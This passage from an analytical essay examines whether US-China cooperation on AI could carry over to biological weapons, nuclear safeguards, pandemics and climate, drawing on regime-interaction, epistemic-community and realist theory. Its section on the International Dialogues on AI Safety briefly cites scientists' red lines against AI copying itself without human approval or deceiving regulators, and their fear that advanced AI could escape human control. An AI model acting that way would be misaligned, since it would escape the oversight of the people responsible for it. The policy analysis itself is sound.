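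Deliberate harm was rare in the sample, but more than a third of the unintended effects were harmful. Officials might have prevented some of these by checking for side effects beforehand. Governments responded to most of the harmful cases once they appeared. They made no collective response to about 80 per cent of the helpful ones, so they may have missed chances to build on them.

### The costs of overlapping rules

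Several regimes often govern the same subject, and none has authority over the others. Raustiala and Victor call this a *regime complex* in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*. For instance, separate agreements on patents, farming and biodiversity set rules on who may use crop genes. Negotiators rarely coordinate such rules closely, and they avoid open contradictions by writing broad rules that governments can interpret in different ways. Officials then learn in practice which interpretations work, and later negotiations focus on those.

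Overlap lets governments *forum shop*, or take a matter to the body most likely to give them the result they want. *Forum Shopping in the Global Intellectual Property Rights Regime* suggests that countries that mostly import patented technology prefer bodies where judges have little power, while exporters prefer bodies that enforce rules strictly. A government may also create pressure to revise a rule it dislikes by promoting another that conflicts with it. Raustiala and Victor call this *strategic inconsistency*.

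Overlapping bodies can also duplicate work. A dispute between Ireland and Britain over a nuclear fuel plant at Sellafield went through procedures under the law of the sea, a convention on the north-east Atlantic and EU law.

Conflicting rules do not always lead to open disputes. By 2008, Gehring and Oberthür counted more than twenty environmental agreements with trade measures, and no government had yet brought a dispute about one to the WTO. Many scholars had feared that WTO rules would severely weaken such agreements, but negotiators learned to write trade restrictions that fitted the rules, and the WTO's appeal judges became more willing to accept them.

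### The new AI bodies and the older regimes

The UN has created two bodies for AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members serve three-year terms independently of governments and companies. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and plans a full one for 2027, according to NDTV's *UN Report Sees Enormous Potential Benefits And Big Risks From AI*. The panel prepared the preliminary report for the first Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The panel provides evidence and the Dialogue gives governments a place to discuss it, but neither can make binding rules.

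Government AI testing institutes, including those of the United States and Britain, have had their own network since 2024 for comparing methods. China is not a member.

China has founded a separate body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The signatories included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Brazil, but The Business Times' *Waico* notes that no member of the G7 or the EU signed. Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported on 9 November that China was the first country to ratify the agreement.

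Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month, when it had 38 signatories. Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, but it gives the same date for Russia's own decree, so Клерк.ру may have confused the two.

WAICO's main appeal is to poorer countries. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that, at the conference that launched it, Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale* adds that he criticised American restrictions on exports of advanced chips. WAICO is therefore meant to spread AI, while the aim of the American controls is to limit who can get the most powerful chips. If Washington turned its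 controls into an international agreement, a country that wanted to join both that agreement and WAICO would face conflicting commitments.

The table gives examples of how work in the AI bodies could affect four older regimes. None of these effects has happened so far.

| Older regime | How AI work could help | How it could harm | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Shared tests show which models could help someone make a weapon | Unreliable detection software leads to false accusations | Cognitive |
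| World Health Organization (WHO) pandemic agreement | Health officials adopt tested models that spot outbreaks early | Limits on dangerous biological data slow the exchange of data on pathogens | Cognitive, commitment |
| Nuclear safeguards | Inspectors adopt tested software for reading satellite images | Demand for electricity leads more countries to build reactors, which need inspecting | Cognitive, behavioural |
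| Climate convention | Officials agree on how to measure the electricity that AI uses | Programmes that spread AI increase emissions | Cognitive, behavioural |

A sensible AI rule could do harm by conflicting with another agreement, such as the WHO pandemic agreement. WHO members adopted that agreement in May 2025, partly to get samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens to laboratories quickly. An AI agreement might restrict some of the same data to keep anyone from using it to train a model that designs pathogens. Governments that had joined both agreements would then have to decide which laboratories could see the data. Because the United States left the WHO in January 2026, it could accept the restriction without having to resolve this conflict.

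Cooperation in other fields can also influence cooperation on AI, the reverse of the effect that supporters of the AI talks hope for. Proposals for international oversight of AI often borrow from nuclear inspections, and the UN panel on AI resembles the one that assesses climate science for governments.

### Using AI to check for biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975, but it has no inspectors and no body that can confirm whether governments comply. Its members spent years negotiating a verification protocol, which the United States rejected in 2001. In September 2025, Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would pioneer an AI system to verify compliance.

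Trump did not explain how the system would work. *The Invisible Inspectors*, an essay supporting the idea in the personal newsletter Malone News, says the State Department has since described specific uses at meetings in Geneva. The essay also proposes its own design, in which software would look for signs of genetic engineering in public DNA databases, search scientific papers and patents for worrying research, and track orders for synthetic DNA and equipment. Sensors would sample air and water, financial analysis would look for hidden programmes, and epidemic models would help distinguish deliberate outbreaks from natural ones.

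Such a system could examine far more information than human inspectors could, but its warnings would need checking. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that it screens 10,000 laboratories, of which 10 do secret weapons work. It flags 9 of those 10 and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the rest. About 100 of the roughly 109 flagged laboratories would then be innocent. Inspectors would have to visit them to find out which, and the Convention has no inspectors to send. Purchase records often would not identify the weapons work, because making vaccines and making weapons require much of the same equipment.

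Governments could also use the results selectively. The essay tests its method on the origins of COVID-19, focusing on the Wuhan Institute of Virology and its American research partners. If Washington's first use of the system were to accuse a Chinese laboratory, Beijing would probably reject the system and might also share less biological data with other countries.

The Convention's members already had a working group on how to strengthen it before Trump's speech. Its chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, spoke at a conference in New Delhi in December 2025. In Asianet Newsable's *Biggest gap in bioweapons governance is 'international situation'*, he says that governments' positions in the group reflect the polarisation of foreign policy. India used the conference to promote a framework for national measures, such as oversight of risky research and domestic reporting. Governments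 could adopt these measures without letting outsiders check them. The American proposal would go further. Any member could block it because the Convention's members decide by consensus, and better software would not remove the political disagreement Meyer described.

The proposal resembles cognitive interaction because it would bring knowledge about AI into decisions about biological weapons. But it began with a technology and an American initiative, not with cooperation on AI. It cannot be spillover from the US-China AI dialogue, which was at a standstill in September 2025.

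Carry-over could still happen. Before relying on detection software, the Convention's members would need to agree on how to measure its errors. They could ask the network of testing institutes for help, much as the members of the endangered species convention asked the World Customs Organization. China would have little reason to accept tests designed by a network it doesn't belong to, but it might accept methods its own officials had worked out with the Americans in the AI dialogue.

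### One AI body or many

Supporters of a central AI body can point to the present confusion. WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026) reports that the UN panel counted more than 40 governance frameworks and sets of ethical guidelines, and found them fragmented, inconsistent and rarely tested. The panel also found that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Those countries could more easily send experts to one body than to ten. A central staff could also look for clashes between AI rules and rules on pathogens or reactors, and propose larger bargains, as the European Commission has done.

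Environmental scholars had a similar debate about whether to create a World Environment Organization. Gehring and Oberthür objected that its supporters assumed separate agreements mostly interfered with one another, when the effects were helpful in most of the 163 cases. This objection is less persuasive for AI, because the helpful cases were concentrated within environmental policy. But a central AI body would not solve the problem of effects across policy fields either, since nuclear inspectors and health officials would still work outside it.

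If governments instead wrote AI rules inside the older bodies, the people who understood the likely side effects would take part in writing them. But governments would also face those bodies' deadlocks. In November 2026, members of a treaty on conventional weapons, who decide by consensus, agreed only to spend two more years working on a possible accord on autonomous weapons. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that seven countries had wanted to start negotiating rules. Meyer, whose country was one of the seven, complained that "diplomats are very slow". Countries that want a treaty could now negotiate one elsewhere, but probably without some of the main military powers.

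Existing bodies look better for carry-over than a new central one, as long as AI specialists work in them. With separate bodies, a deadlock over autonomous weapons need not stop work on biology, but in a central body that required consensus, one government could block both. A central body would probably also have to start without the United States, which opposes global governance of AI.

### Effects without trust

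If this view is right, the AI talks will affect other issues only if they produce something specific that people can use or must obey, such as a testing method, a definition of an incident or a restriction on data. Friendly meetings alone would not be enough. Anyone could check whether officials had copied a definition from an AI agreement into a biological one by comparing the two texts and asking the officials where they found the wording.

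If the officials could test a method for themselves, they would not need to trust the other government in order to use it. A Chinese biologist, for example, could run an American test on a Chinese model and see whether the test worked. But the recipient of a warning based on secret data has to believe the sender.

AI commitments can change what the United States and China accept in another field only if both take part in that field's agreements or institutions. Both belong to the Biological Weapons Convention and accept some nuclear safeguards. The United States has left the WHO and announced in January 2026 that it would leave the climate convention. AI commitments should therefore have more influence on biological weapons and nuclear safeguards than on pandemics and climate, though useful knowledge could spread to all four fields.

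Neofunctionalists would expect a similar order, but they argue that AI officials have to seek help from another field. In regime interaction, biologists could adopt a published AI test without the AI officials knowing.

Harmful effects would support this view as much as helpful ones. For example, if health officials found that an AI agreement was delaying the exchange of pathogen data, that would be carry-over from AI to pandemics.

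## The view that scientists carry cooperation across issues

A testing method can pass from an AI agreement into a biological one, but somebody has to devise the method and persuade officials to use it. Peter Haas, whose father Ernst developed neofunctionalism, thought that networks of experts do much of this. If he is right, American and Chinese scientists who agree about the dangers of AI could bring their governments closer together on AI. It is harder to say whether they could also do so on pandemics or nuclear weapons.

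### What makes experts a community

Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on expert networks, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members can come from any discipline, but they must share four things:

- values that give them a reason to act
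- beliefs about what causes a problem and what different policies would do about it
- standards for judging whether a claim is valid
- a common policy enterprise, meaning practices aimed at a set of problems, usually in the belief that people will be better off as a result.

These criteria exclude most groups of experts. Economists share methods and a good deal of knowledge but not political aims, though a school of economists, such as the Keynesians, might qualify. Campaigners against whaling share an aim without necessarily sharing a theory of whale populations. Haas suggested that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from a policy debate if the evidence undermined their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on.

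Scientists' influence begins with uncertainty about how something works, such as what a chemical does to the ozone layer, rather than about another government's motives. Officials often don't notice how little they know until a crisis or a failed policy exposes it. They then turn to experts, who explain the causes, rule out some options and may change how officials see their country's interests. Some experts also take posts in ministries or international secretariats, where they can keep applying their ideas after the crisis. If experts with the same beliefs advise several governments, those governments' policies can converge without a bargain.

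### Cleaning up the Mediterranean

In 1975 governments around the Mediterranean, including those of Israel, Egypt, Greece and Turkey, adopted a joint plan to study and reduce the sea's pollution. They signed a convention the next year, with rules on dumping at sea and on oil emergencies. In 1980 they agreed to control pollution from land as well, which was more expensive because it covered factories and sewage.

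Algeria at first saw pollution control as a threat to its industrial development. *Do regimes matter?*, Peter Haas's 1989 study of the Mediterranean Action Plan, credits a community of ecologists and their allies with much of the later change in Algeria and elsewhere. The UN Environment Programme supported their research and brought them into the plan's work. As governments set up environmental agencies, some of these experts gained posts or regular access to ministers. Egypt created a national environmental agency in 1982, and Algeria passed a broad environmental law in 1983. Haas found that governments changed their policies more, complied more fully and supported stronger rules where the experts had a firm place in the administration.

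The comparison between countries is the most convincing part of the study, because they all shared the same sea and had access to much the same science. But governments chose whom to appoint. A government that was already growing worried about pollution might both hire ecologists and tighten its rules, in which case the appointments would be partly a result of that worry. The network was also looser than the definition suggests. Haas noted that several groups of natural scientists worked with the ecologists but shared only some of their beliefs.

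### Nuclear strategists and Soviet scientists

Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, found a similar process in nuclear strategy, where it would be least likely if Hoffmann's argument about high politics were right. Leaders had no experience of a war between two nuclear powers, so they had to base their expectations on theory. Around 1960, American strategists, economists and physicists supplied that theory. They argued that enemies share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants, and that each is safer when both could survive an attack and retaliate.

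Defences against missiles could therefore be dangerous. A country that trusted its defences to stop a weakened retaliation might be tempted to strike first, and its rival would build more missiles to overcome them. Members of this community advised the Kennedy administration, and the American government later based negotiations on their ideas. The Soviets took years to accept them. When American officials argued against missile defences at a summit in 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, replied that defence was moral. Adler nonetheless credits the American theorists with the arrangements that grew out of the 1972 treaty limiting these defences.

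Adler's community was American, so a network can begin in only one of the rival countries. It also consisted of several factions, united mainly by their opposition to other schools of thought, and politicians chose which of its ideas survived.

In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista used Russian archives and interviews to study how outside ideas reached Soviet leaders. Scientists from both blocs had been meeting at the Pugwash conferences since 1957. In 1962 participants proposed sealed, automatic earthquake detectors to monitor a ban on underground nuclear tests. Nikita Khrushchev showed interest, but the 1963 test ban did not cover underground tests. In 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences let an American environmental group put detectors near the main Soviet test site, demonstrating in practice monitoring that governments had argued about for decades.

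Evangelista concluded that such contacts were at times crucial in encouraging Soviet restraint on nuclear tests, missile defences and conventional forces, but that their influence depended on how the state was organised. In a centralised system, scientists could do very little without the leader's attention, but with it they could help change policy quickly, because few other people could block the change. When Russian politics opened up under Boris Yeltsin, outsiders found it easier to reach officials but harder to get their ideas carried out.

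China's political system is centralised, so a few scientists trusted by Xi Jinping could matter more than a large network without access to him. American scientists have more ways to be heard, through Congress, companies and the press, but so do their opponents.

### Who chooses the experts

Leaders may consult experts because they already agree with them. Peter Haas conceded that officials sometimes want advice to justify a policy, or someone to blame if it fails. But he argued that advisers brought in for political reasons can still move a policy towards goals the officials did not have in mind. Gorbachev's nuclear testing pause fits both views. He announced it in 1985, before the American detectors arrived, so the detectors cannot have caused it. They may have helped him defend and prolong it, and he may already have heard similar arguments from Soviet scientists.

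Expert agreement can also follow political agreement. The Mediterranean governments adopted their plan first, and the plan then strengthened the ecologists. Haas recommended comparing governments that the experts advised with governments they did not advise, before and after the experts became active, and asking which other policies had been possible. Few scholars have tested the idea so thoroughly. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) found that most research still concentrated on groups of scientists and on single cases. Scholars are also more likely to write about a network that seems to have changed something than about one that was ignored.

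Scientists can agree for good reasons without their governments cooperating. Haas cites negotiations over commodity prices in which better knowledge convinced governments that cooperating would bring no joint gains, and the effort collapsed. American and Chinese scientists might agree that an AI system is dangerous, but one government might conclude that it should build the system first.

Rival governments can also shut the network down. Studies that Haas reviewed found that contacts between officials of different countries weakened as the issues they discussed became matters of high politics. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a study of American and Russian nuclear programmes in the 1990s, finds that a network of scientists and strategists was behind the cooperation. Many of the programmes eventually faltered, and observers have often blamed high-level politics and changing national interests.

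### From one subject to another

Peter Haas's article gives reasons both to expect carry-over and to doubt it. Experts can create what Ernst Haas called substantive linkage by showing officials how one problem affects another. But Peter Haas also thought that an epistemic community holds together partly because its members are reluctant to take on policy agendas outside their common enterprise. A network that unites over AI might therefore avoid taking a position on warhead numbers, since its members could disagree about them.

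An expert's authority is also hard to transfer between fields. An official who trusts a computer scientist's judgement of an AI model has little reason to trust her judgement of a virus. But the physicist Alvin Weinberg argued that scientists often have influence well beyond the fields they trained in, and the Pugwash conferences give his view some support. The conferences began with nuclear weapons and took up chemical and biological weapons in 1959. The organisers kept the forum and its contacts, but they had to recruit biologists.

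Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who worked with Pugwash, helped persuade the Nixon administration to give up biological weapons in 1969. Pugwash deserves only a small part of the credit, however, because Nixon acted unilaterally and Meselson had his own connections in Washington. The Soviet biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, a vice-president of the Academy of Sciences, urged his government to use the new genetics for weapons. The Soviet Union then ran a large secret programme in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention. Ovchinnikov understood the biology as well as Meselson did but had different aims, which is why Haas made values one of his criteria.

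So far, people and methods have moved mostly from the older fields into AI. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation founded in 2001, added biological dangers to its nuclear work and in 2024 set up an international forum on AI and biology. American nuclear weapons officials have helped the AI company Anthropic build software that recognises dangerous questions about nuclear technology. Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, drew on Adler's nuclear study for an article on military AI, according to a comment under *The emergence of cooperation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

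*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) also draws on arms control, citing the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to monitor nuclear tests. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that shared protocols and ways of verifying AI agreements may be among the safer subjects for rivals to research together.

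In these examples, nuclear and biological expertise helps with AI. For the hoped-for carry-over, people would have to bring something from AI work back to their own fields. If American and Chinese biologists met to test whether AI models could help someone make a pathogen, and later used the same contacts to exchange information about an outbreak, the AI work would have helped with pandemics, provided they had not already known each other through public health. As with functional spillover, biology looks like the most likely field and climate the least likely, because AI testing needs biologists but not climate scientists. Nuclear specialists handle secrets and have less freedom to keep in touch.

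### Two candidates in AI

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are private meetings of Chinese and Western scientists, including the Canadian Yoshua Bengio and Tsinghua University's Andrew Yao, who have both won the Turing Award for computing. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) highlight two of the group's statements in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. One, signed at Ditchley in England, called for coordinated global action on AI risks. The other, signed in Beijing, set "red lines" that AI should not cross, such as copying itself without human approval or deceiving regulators. It also opposed AI that would substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, so the scientists had already taken a position that touches on nuclear and biological weapons. Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises the Dialogues, and so is not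 a neutral judge of them.

The International AI Safety Report reviews the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers might reduce them. Governments commissioned it at the 2023 summit on AI safety in Bletchley, England. Bengio chairs it, and its first full edition appeared in January 2025. About thirty governments, including the American and Chinese ones, nominated advisers for that edition.

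| Haas's criterion | International Dialogues on AI Safety | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Shared values | Yes: signatories put preventing a catastrophe above national rivalry | Contributors do not have to share any |
| Shared causal beliefs | Mostly: signatories think advanced AI could escape human control | Partly: contributors disagree about how likely this is |
| Shared standards of validity | Partly: they have similar training but no agreed test for loss of control | Mostly: they assess published research |
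| Common policy enterprise | Yes: red lines and ways to check that developers respect them | No: it makes no policy recommendations |

The Dialogues come close to an epistemic community, but their participants lack knowledge as firm as that of marine scientists, who could measure the pollution in a sample of seawater. AI researchers have no comparable measure of whether a future system would escape control. The signatories also agree partly because the organisers invited people who already took the danger seriously, so their statements are weak evidence of what AI scientists in general believe. The Report brings together a wider range of opinion, so it is better understood as a body of knowledge than as a community. Both the Report and the UN's scientific panel could still give American and Chinese officials a common starting point.

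There is no good evidence yet that either has changed a government's position. The governments may also have needed less persuading than the scientists supposed. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 government and company documents from the two countries, collected in April 2024, and found at least moderate overlap on every major risk category they tracked except privacy. They did not measure how consistently different researchers classified the texts, and about two thirds of the documents were Chinese. Trump has since rescinded an important American source, a Biden order. Still, the overlap makes it harder to credit the scientists with any later agreement between the governments, because both sides had already expressed many of the same concerns.

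### Working together under tighter limits

American and Chinese researchers collaborate with each other more than researchers from any other two countries do, according to Bucknall and colleagues. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American researchers. It kept that position in later years, though the data for 2023 and 2024 were too incomplete to use. Most American papers on AI safety had no foreign co-author at all.

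These figures show that the two countries' scientists can work together while their governments barely talk, but not that the scientists form an epistemic community. Two people can write a paper about making a model more reliable without agreeing on any policy, and by Haas's criteria they would then only be members of a discipline. Most of the data also predate the latest restrictions.

When the United States and China renewed their science and technology agreement in December 2024, they limited it to basic research and excluded critical technologies such as AI. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. That April, the US National Institutes of Health barred institutions in China from its restricted databases of health and genetic information. In May the US government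 said it would revoke the visas of Chinese students in critical fields, though Trump soon said Chinese students were welcome.

Governments have some good reasons for caution. Bucknall and colleagues warn that safety research can also make models more capable, that testing whether models can help with weapons can expose secrets, and that a partner could hide a backdoor in jointly built software. But limits imposed for one reason can also cut off contacts that would be useful for another. The ban on sharing health data, for example, affects the biologists whose contacts would be needed to extend cooperation from AI to pandemics.

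## The view that issues should be kept apart, and the view that talks change little

When governments cut scientific contacts over one dispute, they also lose help with other problems. Supporters of compartmentalization want to prevent this by linking cooperation on shared dangers to as few other issues as possible. They accept that an AI dialogue kept separate in this way may do little to help nuclear or climate talks.

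Realists, who think that power and interest decide when states cooperate, expect AI talks to change little elsewhere even if they last.

### A space station and three suspensions

Four recent cases show what happened to cooperation between rivals when the wider relationship got worse.

| Case | Trigger | What stopped | What went on | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Space Station, 2022 | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | Most other joint space projects | The station | It never stopped |
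| China's countermeasures, August 2022 | Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | Three sets of military talks, climate talks, and work on drugs, crime and migration | Trade, and talks on auditing Chinese companies | Climate talks from November 2022, military talks during 2024 |
| New START, February 2023 | The war in Ukraine and a dispute over inspections | Data exchanges and most notifications (inspections had already stopped) | Limits on weapons, and notice of missile launches | Never: the treaty expired in February 2026 |
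| Nuclear consultations, July 2024 | American arms sales to Taiwan | A second round of talks | Contacts on AI | No new round by November 2026 |

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. *ISS Cooperation Still Standing, But Will it Survive Russia’s Invasion of Ukraine?* describes how quickly cooperation on other space projects broke down. Russia withdrew all 85 of its staff from the European launch site in French Guiana and stopped selling rocket engines to American companies. Germany suspended its work on a joint telescope. But flight controllers in Houston and Moscow kept running the International Space Station as before. NASA said the new American export controls still allowed civil space cooperation, according to Scientific American's *Russia’s Invasion of Ukraine Strains International Space Station Partnership*.

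That July the head of Russia's space agency suggested that Russia would leave the station "after 2024", according to Digital Trends' *NASA confirms ISS will host cosmonauts through 2028*. Russia then agreed in April 2023 to stay until 2028, and in July 2026 to stay until 2030. A month before the second extension, an air leak in the Russian section forced five of the seven crew members to shelter in an American capsule. *Russia Agrees to ISS Operations, Seat-Swaps, Through 2030* (2026) reports that the two agencies still disagree about how serious the leaks are.

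China's countermeasures of August 2022 went much further beyond the original dispute. They followed a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, and Beijing regards such visits as support for Taiwan's independence. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022) lists eight measures, the last of which suspended talks on climate change, a subject unrelated to Taiwan. Biden and Xi agreed to restart the climate talks when they met in Bali that November. Defence officials did not resume their policy talks until January 2024, and senior regional commanders did not speak until that September.

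But Beijing was selective. Three weeks after announcing the countermeasures, it signed an agreement that let American inspectors check the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. Without the agreement, American law could have forced those companies off American stock exchanges.

New START, a 2010 treaty, limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons and allowed each country 18 inspections a year. The two governments paused inspections in March 2020 because of COVID-19. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023) reports that when Washington tried to restart them in August 2022, Russia exempted all its facilities, complaining that travel and visa restrictions kept its inspectors out of the United States. In November, Russia postponed a meeting of the treaty's commission, blaming the state of relations. Putin's announcement in February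 2023 therefore completed a six-month withdrawal.

*Russia Suspends the New START Treaty* (2023), from the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, describes the suspension as an attempt to force concessions over Ukraine. Russia also argued that inspections could help Ukraine attack Russian bases, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. This may have been an excuse, but Ukraine had struck a base for Russian nuclear-capable bombers in December 2022. If the fear was sincere, nobody could have kept the treaty entirely separate from the war, because both involved the same aircraft.

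American officials often present compartmentalization as US policy. Secretary of State Antony Blinken responded to Putin by offering to discuss arms limits "irrespective of anything else going on in the world". But Washington had broken off a separate strategic stability dialogue with Moscow after the invasion, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

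In the fourth case, American and Chinese officials met in November 2023 for their first nuclear arms control talks in nearly five years. China later declined another round and blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. Washington had approved four packages since the meeting, worth just over $1 billion in total, according to *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024). But American officials had already been complaining for weeks that China was ignoring their proposals, according to a reporter's question in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024* (2024). Beijing was enlarging its arsenal and may have wanted a reason to stop the talks. The case is therefore weak evidence that disputes over Taiwan can end cooperation that China values.

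### What the survivors have in common

The space station and the missile notices had several advantages. Both countries depended on them, people ran them as part of their daily work, and they needed few decisions from political leaders.

Mutual dependence looks like the most important factor. Russian engines keep the station in orbit, and American solar panels supply power to the Russian section. At least one person from each country must be aboard to operate the two sections. The launch notices protect both countries, since neither wants its missile tests mistaken for an attack. The audit agreement also fits, since Chinese companies wanted American investors and American investors owned shares in those companies.

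Operational staff are clearly not enough to keep a joint project going, since Moscow called home the Russian engineers who were doing practical work in French Guiana. Low visibility doesn't explain the space station's survival either, because the station is among the best-known joint projects in the world, though its daily running gets little attention. Low visibility may matter more for the missile notices, since a leader gains little by cancelling them in public.

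The political scientist William Bianco, who studied the station's operations for years, doubts that its two halves depend heavily on each other. He wrote in SpaceNews in April 2022 that the United States could adapt other spacecraft to manage the station's orbit. But that would have taken time, and in the weeks after the invasion neither country could have left without putting the station at risk. This may have been enough to keep the partnership going through the worst of the crisis.

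The AI dialogue has few of these protections. Presidents announce its progress at summits, it has no known working staff, and neither country would lose much immediately if it stopped. Regular use could eventually make the incident channel valuable to both, but a channel can still fail in a crisis. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

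### An oasis in a desert

China has objected to the principle of keeping issues apart. In September 2021 the American climate envoy, John Kerry, asked Chinese officials to treat climate as a "stand-alone issue", according to the South China Morning Post. Foreign Minister Wang Yi refused. In remarks published by China Daily (2021), he said the Americans wanted climate cooperation to be an oasis, but an oasis surrounded by deserts would sooner or later turn to desert too.

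Part of the argument is about fairness, since keeping issues apart favors whichever government wants cooperation more on the subject at hand. Washington could ask for Chinese help on climate while restricting Chinese technology and arming Taiwan, and Beijing would have given up a way to object. From Beijing's point of view, separating the issues is a concession to the United States.

Wang's remark was also a forecast, and it was partly right. The two governments still issued a joint climate declaration in Glasgow two months later, but China suspended the talks the following August. This is poor evidence that climate cooperation naturally fails when the wider relationship worsens, because Beijing made both the forecast and the decision that fulfilled it. A Chinese commentary in China Daily (2023) was more hopeful. It agreed that climate cooperation depends on the wider relationship, but argued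 that cooperation could improve as well as decline.

### Separating AI safety from chips

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in the Brookings commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, propose a compartmentalized AI dialogue. Technical experts from both governments would meet regularly to discuss a short list of dangers, such as cyberattacks, weapons and unreliable models in critical infrastructure. The agenda would exclude export controls, Chinese access to American models, and any pressure on China to restrict its open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the 2024 Geneva talks veered into politics and trade because the two delegations were mismatched.

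The idea of "parallel" action comes from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Each government would test its models and share its methods for its own benefit, without demanding anything in return. This would help protect testing from disputes over other issues. A government that tests models to prevent accidents at home has no reason to stop when its rival sells weapons to Taiwan, though it could stop sharing what it learned.

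The chip rule of November 2026 was a mild test of the proposal. *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Bessent, who leads the AI talks for Washington, had pushed for tighter controls for months and got them hours before Trump left for Asia. Beijing objected, but the presidents still discussed AI in Shenzhen three days later, so the new restrictions did not stop contact on AI risk. The article also reports that Trump's courtship of Xi had slowed the rule, which means the wish for good relations had already affected chip policy.

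Taiwan would be a harder test. In September, Beijing reportedly warned that it would call off the Washington summit if Trump approved a 14-billion-dollar arms package, according to *Arms, chips and communiqués* (2026). That summit produced the agreement on the AI dialogue, so cancelling it would have prevented or at least delayed the agreement. If Trump approved the package and AI officials continued to meet, the case for compartmentalization would be much stronger.

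### Who gains more

Realists doubt that protecting the talks would achieve much. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that insecure states ask who will gain more from cooperation, as well as whether both will gain. A state may refuse a deal that benefits it if its rival could gain more and use the difference against it. Theorists call this a concern for *relative gains*.

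In 1988 Joseph Grieco expressed the idea as a formula. If a state gains V from a deal and its partner gains W, the deal is worth V − k(W − V) to the state, where k measures how much it worries about the gap. Suppose the United States would gain 3 from sharing AI tests and China would gain 5. If k is 0.5, the deal is worth 2 to the United States, which accepts. If k is 2, the deal is worth −1 and the United States refuses, although the deal would make it safer. Grieco expected k to be higher between rivals than between allies, and higher where a gain could add to military power.

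On this view, there is no reason to expect success in the AI talks to help elsewhere, because it changes neither the gains from a nuclear deal nor the value of k. The information exchanged could even increase suspicion. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials support the talks partly because the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Beijing could reasonably see that insight as a relative gain for the United States.

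Robert Powell replied to Grieco and Waltz in 1991. In his model, relative gains prevent cooperation when a state could benefit from using its advantage in war. If war would be destructive enough to both sides, relative gains matter much less. Nuclear weapons would make a war between the United States and China extremely destructive, which should make cooperation easier than Waltz's argument suggests. Powell's reply is weaker for AI if either government believes that a large lead could let it disarm the other or win a limited war over Taiwan.

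Another realist argument, made by George Downs and his colleagues in 1996, is that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little that they would not have done anyway. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons may be an example. MacCarthy and Schonander write that neither government's decision to keep humans in control depended on the other's, and that the two sides negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement. They recommend this as a model for the AI dialogue, but a realist would say it shows that the talks changed nothing. The statement may have reassured each side a little, but there is no evidence that it altered either country's nuclear forces.

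### Talks as something to withhold

Feng (2026), in *Donald Trump’s Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China’s Hands*, gives one reason why governments compete over whether to hold talks, even if the talks change little. American presidents want meetings with Xi, so Beijing can ask for something in return for attending and punish Washington by staying away. Feng notes that the arms package for Taiwan was still awaiting Trump's approval in November, and that Trump wanted Xi to come to the G20 summit in December.

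This tactic does not always work. Washington cleared a separate $11 billion package for Taiwan in December 2025, although Trump was already planning to visit Beijing. He may also have his own reasons for delaying the larger package. Chinese threats depend on how much the American president wants a meeting, so they could have less effect on a less eager president.

Still, this suggests that carry-over can be harmful, because each new dialogue that Washington values gives Beijing something else to suspend. A successful AI dialogue could therefore make the United States more cautious about arming Taiwan without making China any more willing to discuss warheads. Washington could use the same tactic if Beijing came to value the exchange more.

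### How AI talks could crowd out other work

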